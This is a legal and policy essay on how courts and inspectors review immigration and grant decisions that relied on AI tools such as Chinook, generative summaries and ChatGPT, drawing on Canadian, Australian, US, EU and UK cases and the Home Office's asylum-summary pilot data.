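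The judge set the refusal aside. He wrote that he did not know whether Chinook was to blame, but warned that if such a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable. That is close to the situation of the asylum official who never reached page 31. The judge could tell that the officer had missed the study plan, but not whether the plan was missing from the officer's screen.

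The officer who refused Farzad Farshid gave almost the same reasons. He had chosen a course in computer networking, which the officer found redundant given his education, too expensive, and not a reasonable progression. Farshid argued that the case notes showed Chinook had made the decision before the officer opened the file. In *Farshid v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Allyson Whyte Nowak answered that the significance of this was "far from clear", that it invited speculation, and that it didn't change the court's role.

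This answer is hard to reconcile with *Haghshenas*, which she cited. There, Brown had called AI irrelevant partly because an officer had made the decision, the point Farshid disputed. Whyte Nowak then compared the reasons with the file and found them consistent. Farshid already had a degree in computer engineering, his study plan was vague, and the job his employer promised him after the course matched one he had held from 2018 to 2020.

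Someone who read only the two officers' notes could hardly have guessed that the court would uphold one refusal and not the other. The outcomes differed because the files differed. But comparing the notes with Farshid's file showed only that the reasons fit his case, not that anyone had considered it. An officer who ticked the same boxes without opening the file would have written the same notes, and the court would still have upheld the refusal.

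In later rulings, courts have asked applicants for more proof. An article on Mondaq, a legal-news site, describes two. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman argued that nearly identical refusals for her and her family showed that the officer had relied on the software. The court said the refusals were alike because the family had all submitted the same documents. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the court had no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. It added that even when an officer does use it, an applicant needs "clear evidence" that this made the decision unfair or unreasonable.

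### The request for Chinook's records

Fatemah Mehrara's lawyers did more to get that evidence. Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production workshop until the pandemic halted it. A Canadian university accepted her for a master's degree in management, and she explained in her study plan which skills she needed to start again. An officer refused her a study permit, doubting that she would go home. The officer thought bringing her son would weaken her ties to Iran and saw no "logical progression" in her studies and career. The notes recorded that Chinook had been used on the file.

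Her lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit by Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches automation in government. They asked the court to treat the official record as incomplete without Chinook's material and to stop presuming, in any case processed with Chinook, that the officer had considered all the evidence. Justice Michael Battista rejected both requests, but Mehrara still won her case.

Under this presumption, the applicant has to show that the officer overlooked something, though a court can infer this under *Cepeda-Gutierrez* when the reasons ignore important evidence. Mehrara's lawyers argued that an officer is less likely to have seen everything when a tool organises and summarises the information. Battista kept the presumption. In his view, "the presence or absence of an analysis" of a piece of evidence in the reasons lets the court tell whether the officer considered it.

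Absence is the more reliable of the two signs. In his letter, the asylum official analyses the applicant's detention and calls it brief, a word he took from the summary. A court using Battista's test could still conclude that he had considered her account.

The lawyers wanted three kinds of material:

| Material | What it contains | Why the judge did not require it |
|---|---|---|
| Working notes | Temporary reminders that officers write to themselves, which a manual likens to a "post-it note" | The court reviews the final reasons, not passing thoughts on the way to them |
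| Risk indicators | Warnings drawn from trends the department has detected | The file recorded "N/A", and the officer testified that she didn't know what the indicators were |
| Spreadsheets | Working notes, risk indicators and application data in one place | Apart from the working notes, the main case system held the same information |

These answers rested on a relevance rule, which requires the government to produce documents that bear on the error an applicant alleges. Battista took Mehrara's main complaint to be that the reasons did not match her evidence, so he needed only her evidence and the reasons to decide it.

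Of the three, Battista was most concerned about risk indicators. They can come from the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for patterns in past applications that ended badly, for example because an officer found fraud, and scans new applications for them. He said that the tool could raise concerns about bias if it produced problematic categories and Chinook imported them. But Mehrara's own evidence described a firewall and a bias-removal process between the tool and Chinook. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, likewise says that the tool's results do not go directly to the officers who decide applications.

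Even without a warning, officers may learn something about an application from how the department sorted it. Other tools automatically approve part of some straightforward applications, and the remaining applications go to officers. An officer who knows this can infer that the software did not classify the application they are reviewing as straightforward. The department says it trains officers not to treat this as a reason to refuse.

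### How Mehrara won

Battista then compared the officer's reasons with the file. Mehrara was taking her son to Canada, but her husband was staying in Iran. The officer had not explained why this made her less likely to return. Her study plan described how the course followed from her training and her business. The officer could disbelieve the plan, but had to say why. Battista set the refusal aside and sent the application to a different officer.

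He found these errors without examining Chinook, which counts in favour of record review. Record review worked here partly because Mehrara had written the study plan herself, knew it mattered, and could see that the reasons did not address it. It also worked because the government has to defend the reasons the officer gave. In *Bista*, a 2026 case that Canadian Lawyer covers in *Federal Court remits case*, the court sent back another student's refusal because the minister's lawyers had tried to supply reasoning the officer had left out. If lawyers could add reasons later, they could read the whole file and fill most gaps of this kind.

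The remedy may not prevent the error the court found from happening again. If the layout of the columns drew the first officer's attention away from the study plan, the second officer could open the same columns and make the same mistake.

Battista ended by warning about the department's "systematic daily deletion" of material that its processing tools generate. He found Mehrara's record complete, but said that records in other cases might not be, particularly where risk indicators are present, and that the deletion "may not reflect best practice".

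The department says Chinook stores no client information because a second database of personal details would raise privacy concerns. That is reasonable, but the main case system already holds those details, and the department could use that system to store a copy of what the officer saw.

### Proving the effect of a missing record

To obtain Chinook's records, an applicant who suspects a problem with the tool must allege an error to which they are relevant. But only the records would show what the officer saw, so without them her allegation is speculation. Because the records are deleted daily, even an applicant who requested them the morning after her refusal could be too late. Mehrara's lawyers did not file the usual motion for documents, because they thought there was nothing left to produce.

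Karas (2026) reports in *AI and accountability* that broad attacks on automation have generally failed in Canadian courts, while applicants who point to specific flaws in the reasoning have done better. That pattern makes sense if the tool is harmless, but it would look much the same if the tool sometimes caused harm. Applicants would still win when they could point to gaps in the reasoning, and they would lose when the tool had influenced the decision in ways they couldn't see.

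Statistics would not fully solve the problem either. Suppose that officers overlook the study plan in 5 percent of applications when they work without Chinook, and in 10 percent when they use it. If the applications are otherwise alike, the tool accounts for half of the overlooked plans in Chinook cases:

(10 − 5) / 10 = 50 percent.

Even if a perfect study showed this, an applicant whose plan an officer overlooked could say only that there was an even chance that Chinook was responsible. A court that wanted "clear evidence" would probably reject her claim. The spreadsheet from her own case could give the court much more information by showing whether the officer's screen included her plan.

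IRCC's 2022 briefing describes *Ocran* as a test case chosen to determine what the record must contain, but the court dismissed it in February 2022 on other grounds. Prehar reports that many later challenges to Chinook were settled before a judge could hear them.

Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on *Mehrara*, concludes that applicants are entitled to learn "not much at all" about such tools through the courts. It recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead. Access requests can show how a tool works in general. A lawyer used one to obtain a chart showing that the department sorts applications into low, medium and high complexity, but a request cannot recover a spreadsheet the department has deleted.

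In *Mehrara*, however, Battista wrote that if a motion for relevant documents proves fruitless, the court should weigh their absence when deciding whether the government has justified its decision. He quoted another judge's warning that officials who withhold what they relied on may put their decisions beyond review. A court could therefore hold missing records against the department, but the applicant would first have to persuade the court that the records were relevant.

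### Generative AI in a refusal letter

Battista's ruling depended on his finding that Chinook, "at least in its current iteration", adds no outside information and does not influence officers by "reworking or making characterizations about the evidence". This may not be entirely true even of a spreadsheet, since a column can hold an applicant's age in full but not easily her argument for changing careers. It would not be true of a generative summary, which characterises the evidence if it describes two nights in custody as "detained briefly".

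He did not require the spreadsheets because the main case system held the same information. That reason would also be weaker for a summary, which can differ from its source. The words "detained briefly", for example, appear nowhere in the asylum transcript. If the department deleted the summary, it would destroy the only copy of what the official had relied on. An applicant in that position would have a stronger claim to the record than Mehrara had, if she knew the summary existed.

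Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was working at McMaster University in Ontario when she applied for permanent residence, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports. In February 2026, the immigration department refused her application, saying that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. But the refusal letter listed duties that weren't hers, including "wiring and assembling control circuits", according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. Adé learned from a disclaimer in the letter that generative AI had supported the processing. The disclaimer also stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision.

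Adé could spot this error at once because the letter listed the invented duties. An omission would have been harder to spot. The officer missed the invented duties during verification, although they conflicted with Adé's whole career.

The department's position on generative AI is hard to follow. In its ministerial briefing, dated the same month, the department says that it does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". In the same document, it lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among its current uses and describes a new internal chatbot that can summarise and analyse text. The department may distinguish between processing an application and deciding it, but that distinction makes no practical difference if an officer refuses an application because of an AI-generated list of duties.

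No Canadian court appears to have ruled on Adé's letter or any other refusal that relied on generative AI. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Karas and Asadi (2026) still base their account of the law in July 2026 on the Chinook cases from 2023 and 2024.

The closest ruling since then is *Horvath*, of 3 November 2026, though nobody in the case alleged that AI was involved. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that a refugee tribunal had stripped a man of his status after learning of a harassment conviction in Hungary. The tribunal quoted a nonexistent Federal Court ruling on the central question of whether harassment was a serious enough crime. Justice Angus Grant found it "completely unclear" where the quotation came from and sent the case back.

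Generative AI is known to invent quotations, but the man's lawyer doubts that it produced this one. He thinks the tribunal carelessly misread the large volume of case law that the government had supplied. The tribunal's parent body says it tells members not to use AI in their decisions. Grant did not need to decide whether AI was responsible, because the quotation was false either way.

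## Which legal rules let a reviewer look behind the reasons?

Canadian applicants who blamed Chinook had to show how it had harmed their cases, usually without the records that might have shown this. Courts elsewhere have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because ministers relied on staff summaries long before software could write them. A challenger needs these courts to rule that a bad summary can make a decision unlawful, and to provide a way to obtain the summary.

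### When a briefing leaves something out

The leading Australian case arose from a uranium deposit that the mining company Peko-Wallsend had found in the Northern Territory, on land that Aboriginal groups were claiming as traditional owners. According to a 1986 case note, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd*, the company's representative gave a public inquiry vague answers suggesting that the deposit lay in the middle of one block. It was in the eastern corner, and the commissioner recommended granting that corner to the claimants. The company then quickly told the minister the true location. After two changes of minister, the department gave the new minister a summary of the outstanding claims that did not mention the deposit or the company's letters, and he approved the grant.

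The High Court of Australia unanimously ruled for the company. The law required the minister to consider the harm a grant might do to others, and the court held that this included the company's newer information about that harm. A digest of the ruling, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, quotes the court as accepting that ministers can't read everything and may rely on summaries, even ones that omit trivial facts. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary acts unlawfully if it omits a material fact that the law requires him to consider.

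The legal error is the same whether a careless clerk left the fact out or a manager deliberately slanted the summary. But someone has to find the omission. Peko-Wallsend had written the missing letters, and the court could compare them with the summary. The asylum applicant also knows what she said on page 31, but she can't make that comparison because she never sees the summary.

### A false sentence in a lawful decision

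A later Australian case concerned how much a summary may leave out. Joseph McQueen, an American living in Australia, lost his visa in 2019 because he failed a character test, and asked the government to restore it. The High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024) describes 213 pages of material, including his handwritten request and letters from his partner and children. The department gave the minister all of it, along with a 13-page summary and a 15-page draft of reasons for refusing. The minister read only the summary and the draft, then adopted the draft as his reasons.

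The draft stated that he had considered McQueen's representations and documents. The lower courts did not accept that he had read them. The evidence included a photograph of a ring binder, open at the signed page, on someone's lap in a car. A reviewer who saw only the reasons would have had no cause to doubt that statement.

The High Court also treated the sentence as inaccurate, but it upheld the decision. The judges held that the minister could rely on a summary alone if it was accurate and gave "a full account of the essential content". McQueen had not argued that the summary contained a mistake or omitted a particular point. The lower courts had ruled for him because they thought the minister had to read the representations himself. The High Court agreed that McQueen's handwriting or the colour of his language might give a reader a different impression, but called these matters of elaboration.

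A summary can therefore differ from the file in a way that changes the decision without being a legal error. A minister might have let McQueen stay after reading his letter, and still have had no legal duty to read it. In the asylum case, a government lawyer could defend "detained briefly" as a matter of tone, but would find it much harder to defend leaving out the beating, which bears directly on what the official had to decide. The Australian judges also cited an earlier ruling that a summary may not be enough if it weakens an argument.

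A briefing can leave out the law as well as the facts. *Mpwerempwer Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v Minister for Territory Families and Urban Housing* (High Court of Australia, 2026) concerned a minister's decision to grant an agribusiness a 30-year licence to extract groundwater. Northern Territory law allowed a licence longer than ten years only if special circumstances justified it. The trade-press report *High Court quashes 30-year water extraction licence granted to agribusiness* says that this condition was new and that two briefings totalling more than 1,660 pages never mentioned it. The minister decided less than one business day after receiving the briefings, which would take almost 28 hours to read at a minute a page.

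The court concluded from the briefings and the timing that the minister had overlooked the condition, and it held the licence invalid whether or not the oversight had affected the outcome. An AI tool that searches policy could cause the same error by missing a recent change in the law, and a court could detect the error in the same way if the department had kept the search results.

### Producing the briefing itself

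English judges have insisted on seeing such documents. *National Association of Health Stores and Another, Regina (on the Application of)* summarises a 2005 challenge to regulations on the herbal product kava-kava. The Court of Appeal held that the minister's ignorance of some research did not invalidate the regulations. The High Court of Australia later cited the case to support its rule on material omissions. A minister therefore need not know everything officials know, so long as the briefing covers what the law makes essential.

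The English judges never saw the briefing, only the government's description of it, which both sides accepted. The court said it would have required the document itself, because even an honest witness may read a document differently from a court. By the same reasoning, a department that relied on an AI summary should produce the summary rather than an official's recollection of it.

Whether judges will treat software like departmental staff is less certain. The Australian judges allowed ministers to rely on summaries partly because the law treats a department's collective knowledge and expertise as the minister's own. They added that the department's mistakes then become the minister's too. The point about expertise fits a language model poorly, because the model is not a civil servant with experience of the department's work. The point about mistakes fits better, because the department chose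 the tool and already had the transcript.

### Questioning the people who decided

American courts have required officials to consider the evidence before deciding, but have been reluctant to let challengers ask them whether they did. The Morgan cases arose from a dispute over what agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and analyse it first. In 1941, after lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record, the Court said that the questioning should not have happened.

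The Court set out exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park without formal findings, and government lawyers later offered sworn statements to justify the decision. The Court dismissed these as post hoc rationalisations and ordered a review based on the full record before the Secretary when he decided. It said a judge might need to question officials who had made no findings. If officials had given reasons at the time, a challenger would first have to make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

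The asylum official gave reasons and acted in good faith, so an American court would probably not let the applicant's lawyers question him. The requirement for a full record might help the applicant more, because the official had the summary in front of him when he decided. The government could respond that the summary was an internal working paper, which American courts often leave out of the record.

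In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), additional evidence exposed a false reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found that the evidence could support adding the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived. Similar evidence would have shown nothing wrong with the asylum official's reasons, because he believed them.

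### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Similar evidence revealed the use of AI in cancelling grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). In April 2025, the US government terminated more than 1,400 of these grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, found that officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had effectively chosen which grants to end.

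NEH staff had already rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE official, looked for more grants to terminate among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

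ChatGPT classified two projects as DEI: a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and an effort to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. Its reason for the second was that the project would shed light on Jewish thought. Fox and his colleague read none of the grant applications. Each proposal had been reduced to a short description and then to a sentence of perhaps 20 words.

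The grantees received nearly identical notices, which could not show why any one grant had been singled out. McMahon, a federal judge in New York, learned how the process worked from emails, spreadsheets and the officials' sworn testimony. The prompt was especially useful evidence because it asked whether a project related "at all" to an undefined subject, wording that favors a yes. McMahon explained that projects mentioning "history" or "culture" in general terms often got that answer.

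*American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University, reports that the judge ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026 and permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. She held that the government had violated constitutional protections for free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE officials had no legal authority to choose the grants. She did not rule that using ChatGPT made the terminations unlawful. Her objections would presumably have applied even if Fox had written every rationale himself.

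The claims also concerned the officials' motives, so testimony about their aims was directly relevant. Someone who alleged only that a summary was careless would probably find it harder to get such testimony. MTSU's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported at the time that it was unclear whether the government would appeal.

### When a score counts as the decision

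Under European data protection law, the software's output can itself count as the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. EU law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but the agency had only produced the score, and the bank had refused the loan. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to explain it because the agency had calculated it.

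If officials refuse nearly every red-flagged claim, a court could apply the same reasoning to the flag. The ruling is harder to apply to a summary, because a summary gives officials no verdict to follow. Someone would also have to show how strongly officials relied on the software.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data to reach the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator must see it and weigh the competing interests.

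An explanation of how a score would change if the data were different is a simple kind of input review. It could show that an applicant's nationality had changed the score, even if no official mentioned nationality or knew that it mattered.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies tools that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk. It exempts a tool that performs only a preparatory task, provided the tool poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence decisions. The Act's introductory text lists indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of such tasks. The exemption never covers tools that profile people, so many risk-scoring tools would remain high-risk. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the tool.

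Summaries are difficult to classify because they are preparatory in the ordinary sense, but one that leaves out a beating, for example, can influence the outcome. The supplier makes the initial classification before putting the tool on the market.

Systems classified as high-risk must log their operation automatically, and the authorities that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. These requirements do not apply to exempt systems. Even for high-risk systems, the general logging rule does not expressly require a copy of each output, and six months may be too short for an asylum appeal.

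The Act originally set most of its high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as asylum, so anyone relying on these rules needs to check which date applies.

### Automation bias as a ground of review

English law has no specific rule against relying too much on software. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, argue that existing grounds for challenging government decisions could cover it, although courts had not yet applied them in this way. The Open Rights Group's lawyers make similar arguments about the Home Office's tools. In the invented asylum case, the grounds might work as follows:

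| Ground | The applicant's argument | What she would need to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant considerations | The official did not consider the beating | The refusal letter and page 31 |
| Error of fact | The official wrongly believed that the file recorded no injury | Page 31 and evidence of what he believed |
| Fettered discretion | The official followed the tool instead of using his own judgement | Evidence of how he used the summary |
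| Duty of inquiry | The official or the department did not take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts | Records of what he opened, or of how the department tested the tool |
| Procedural fairness | She should have had a chance to correct the summary | The summary, or at least proof that he had one |

The argument about relevant considerations is the easiest to prove, because the applicant doesn't need to mention software. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that a person can see from the decision that something is missing, and the court may not need to ask whether automation bias was the cause. Mehrara won in Canada in much the same way. This ground helps an applicant less when the decision letter covers every point but the AI's summary put the inconsistencies first.

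They think a claim that depends on automation bias itself would be much harder. Their example is a triage system in which every case flagged as high-risk ends in an adverse decision. The court might have to decide whether officials had come to rely too heavily on the flags. The best evidence would probably be data on how often officials depart from the flags, but departments may not collect it in enough detail or publish it. Even a refusal rate of 100 percent would not prove over-reliance, because accurate flags could produce the same pattern.

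The duty of inquiry, which English lawyers call the Tameside duty, might allow a broader challenge. It requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need. The Open Rights Group's lawyers argue that a heightened version of this duty requires the Home Office to check its tools' accuracy, their effect on the quality of decisions, and the alternatives to them. If they are right, an applicant might be able to challenge the department's testing without proving how an official used a particular summary.

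They also argue that fairness gives asylum seekers a right to know about the tool and see its output. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the Home Office said it would not tell applicants about the tool, because the summary was an additional aid and officials still had to review the full transcript. This is reasonable if officials do review the transcript, but if they don't, the policy keeps applicants from learning that there is anything to challenge.

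The opinion argues a case on behalf of a campaign group, and no court appears to have ruled on its arguments about these tools. A court could accept that officials must consider the full interview without accepting that applicants have a right to see every working summary.

### Getting the evidence to court

Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has proposed ways to make such challenges more practical. In *AI and Public Law*, a November 2025 lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) noted that English courts reviewing government decisions rarely order disclosure or hear witnesses. They rely instead on the duty of candour, which requires a public body to volunteer the relevant facts, even damaging ones.

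Sales suggested that when someone challenges an automated system's decision, this duty should apply before the claim begins. Claimants need the court's permission to proceed, and without early information they may be unable to show even an arguable case. He also thought courts should be more willing to extend the usual three-month time limit. He suggested that if there are signs of a systemic problem, courts could require the authority to explain how its system works and what results it produces.

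These proposals would address the difficulty Canadian applicants faced, because the party holding the records would have to provide information first. However, a lecture does not bind courts, and Sales was mainly discussing systems that make decisions or strongly shape them. An early duty of candour would also help little if the department had already deleted the summary.

He is more lenient about reasons given after the decision. He said that courts should be as suspicious of post hoc rationalisation in automated decisions as in any others. But he thought courts should in principle be more open to later explanations where a system could not easily produce reasons at the time, as long as judges examined those explanations carefully. Accepting a later explanation would be risky if a language model wrote it, since a model can produce a fluent argument for an answer that it reached in another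 way.

Sales also said that a human's use of an automated system could be lawful only if the person exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. The asylum official had the authority, and he checked the transcript for the dates. He did not consider all the relevant data, but he would probably have told a court that he had.

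### A judge who disclosed his summaries

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a dispute over the disclosure of documents, the British tax judge Christopher McNall volunteered in his decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers. He said that he had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate, that he had not used AI for legal research, and that the judgement was his own. He considered the case suitable for using AI because he was deciding it on written submissions and did not have to assess anyone's credibility.

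The parties had made those submissions, so they could tell if McNall's decision overlooked one of their arguments. They still had to take his word that the summaries were accurate. The Open Rights Group's lawyers accept that summaries could be invaluable to a busy judge managing a case with a lot of correspondence, partly because the parties can correct misunderstandings at a hearing. McNall held no hearing, but his disclosure told the parties that the summaries existed. An asylum seeker who was told the same could ask for the summary of her case.

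### The case for restraint

Courts also have good reasons not to examine every summary. Suppose 10,000 applicants a year asked a judge to compare a 50-page transcript with its summary, and each comparison took two hours. This would occupy more than 12 judges working 1,600 hours a year each. Many comparisons would reveal only harmless omissions. Disclosure also burdens both sides, and Sales quoted an earlier judge's warning that it can be "oppressive and unnecessary".

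People also need decisions to be final. A fault in one tool could cast doubt on thousands of past decisions, including grants that people have relied on to take jobs or rent homes. Sales suggested that courts might need to make orders that do justice to the parties but give a department time to repair a system that generally works.

English courts must also normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. This rule avoids pointless repeat decisions, but it requires a judge to predict what an official would have decided with the full file. That is much harder when the summary left out a beating than when it left out a street name, because an official who had read about the beating might have believed the rest of the applicant's account.

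Officials may also stop writing frankly if their notes can end up in court. This is a good reason to protect a colleague's tentative advice, but keeping a language model's summaries won't make its later ones less frank. An official's questions to a chatbot are harder to classify because they may reveal passing doubts, like the temporary notes in Mehrara's case, but may also have shaped the answer, as Fox's question did.

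These concerns are stronger reasons to limit when courts examine summaries than to let departments delete them. Storing a one-page summary with the transcript would add little work, and a judge would need to read it only when an applicant had pointed to something the decision seemed to overlook.

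## What have quality checks on decisions found in practice?

Courts see only decisions that someone challenges, but departments also check samples of their own decisions, including ones nobody has complained about. The Home Office relied partly on such a check when it tested whether its AI tools affected the quality of asylum decisions.

The Home Office has two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises interview transcripts, as the software in the invented case does. Asylum Policy Search answers officials' questions about an applicant's country by finding and summarising the department's policy notes. The Open Rights Group says both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, though the Home Office has publicly said only that it uses a large language model.

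### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested the summarising tool at two asylum offices, in two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. Sixty officials had summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 others worked without them in each phase. The officials logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32 percent) less to review each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

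Assessors then scored a sample of decisions from both groups in Calibre, the department's system for recording quality assessments. A similar proportion passed in each group, and none of the recorded reasons for failure concerned the tool. Interviewers asked 11 users about over-reliance, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality".

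The comparison group made this a better test than a survey of satisfied users. But the finding is weak evidence that the summaries were harmless, mainly because technical specialists had read every summary first. They removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. So the pilot tested the tool together with specialist screening.

The removals may also have made the two groups less alike. If the tool tends to fail on long or confusing interviews, removing those cases gave the officials who used summaries an easier set, while similar cases stayed in the comparison group. That could have inflated both the time saved and the quality scores. The 23-minute figure also leaves out the time the specialists spent reading.

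The quality check covered decisions but not summaries. An assessor who opened the transcript might have found that an official had overlooked something, but wouldn't have blamed the tool without also seeing the summary. The check found no tool-related failures, but that would be expected even if the summaries had caused some.

The interviews add little. Users said that the summary could not influence them because it doesn't replace any stage of the process, but an official can complete every stage and still read the transcript with the summary in mind. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were just as sure that the position of the stockings had not mattered. Asking the officials which points they had taken from the summary without checking them would have been more useful.

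The Home Office acknowledged that its methods relied on self-reporting and that it had chosen the offices because they were available, and it recommended a full evaluation after deployment. The pilot was also too small to detect modest differences in quality. The often-quoted finding that 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries represents six of the 26 people who responded to the survey.

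Outsiders can't easily get the missing information. Someone asked the department for more information about the evaluation of the pilots, and it refused. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner upheld the refusal on the grounds that the material concerned the formulation of government policy and that someone had supplied information in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

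### What the quality scores measure

The pilot's result also depends on how well Calibre scores separate good decisions from bad ones. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, describes the scoring system. His inspectors analysed the scores of about 3,040 decisions that assessors had routinely sampled in the year to October 2025.

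| Score | Meaning | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 20% minor errors | 39% |
| 2 | 20% or more minor errors | 15% |
| 3 | At least one significant error | 23% |
| 4 | At least one fail error, but the outcome is probably correct | 18% |
| 5 | At least one fail error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 6% |

Only the top two scores count as satisfactory. The Home Office wants 75 percent of decisions to reach them, but the inspectors found that 54 percent did. The department's own analysis for the same year found 62 percent, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the National Audit Office found significant or fail errors in 42 percent of sampled decisions for the year to May 2025.

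Senior caseworkers are supposed to recheck the assessors' work, but several offices were not doing so. Where they did, only 38 percent of the assessments of decisions were satisfactory. In the pilot, similar scores with and without summaries are therefore less reassuring, because two assessors might score the same decision differently, and that inconsistency can hide a real difference between the groups.

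The Chief Casework Team checked 47 grants of asylum more searchingly, and Tuckett reports that 37 of them contained too little evidence for a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect. The routine rate of 6 percent would give about three. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the team looked only at grants and the routine sample also covers refusals. Still, the gap is very large, and it suggests that what assessors find depends heavily on what they look for.

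Hardly any of these errors can have come from the summarising tool, because only six of the 252 decision-makers the inspectors surveyed in July 2025 had used it. Case files from before the rollout showed officials asking applicants to keep their answers short, failing to explore important facts, and recording and weighing the facts badly. Anything the interviewer never let the applicant say is missing from both the transcript and the summary, so a reviewer can't recover it by comparing the two.

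That record is a fair argument for trying a summarising tool, because officials without one missed a good deal. It also makes the tool's mistakes harder to spot. An assessor who finds in 2026 that an official overlooked a beating will have seen the same kind of error in many decisions made without AI, and so has no particular reason to ask to see the AI's summary.

The inspectors found that some officials had already chosen their own AI tools, and had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with this. The department can hardly review a summary made this way unless the official kept a copy.

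### What happened after the rollout

The summarising tool became operational on 27 April 2026. The next day, Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that the department was still setting out how to evaluate it and collect feedback.

Norris was asked what would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. He cited officials' duty to read all the evidence and the quality checks on their decisions. Neither measure stops a bad summary from reaching caseworkers, because the duty to read depends on the official noticing the problem, and the quality checks depend on an assessor noticing that the official missed it.

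Specialists continued to check some summaries. Illingworth, quoting the department's replies to freedom-of-information requests, reports that specialists checked 203 summaries, passed 139 and failed 45, or 22 percent. The other 19 are unexplained. If all of them failed, the failure rate would be 32 percent.

A second reviewer looked at 56 summaries that the first had failed or flagged, and failed 30 of them. If the 56 included all 45 of the original failures, at least 15 of those did not fail again. Specialists evidently disagree quite often about what counts as a failure. Even by the second reviewers' lower count, 30 of the 203 summaries, or 15 percent, failed.

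The Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth gets a similar share by assuming one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases the department handles in a month, over four months. But the tool was in use for only about three of those months, and some cases would have had no new interview to summarise. The true share could be several times higher, but even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked just 2 percent.

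If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the small share they reviewed is enough to estimate the underlying failure rate at first review, which is probably between 17 and 28 percent. The small share still matters because nearly all the other summaries went to officials without a specialist having read them.

### How a summary passes

Under the rule the Home Office described in September 2026, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency with the facts. The marking form has three other criteria, including relevance, which concerns whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A low score from specialists for relevance can't by itself fail a summary.

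The summary in the invented case might well pass, because it tells the official what the claim is about and nothing in it plainly contradicts the transcript. A specialist who noticed that the beating was missing could fail the summary as no use for orientation, but the rule doesn't require this. The specialist could equally pass it with a low mark for relevance, even after finding the distortion.

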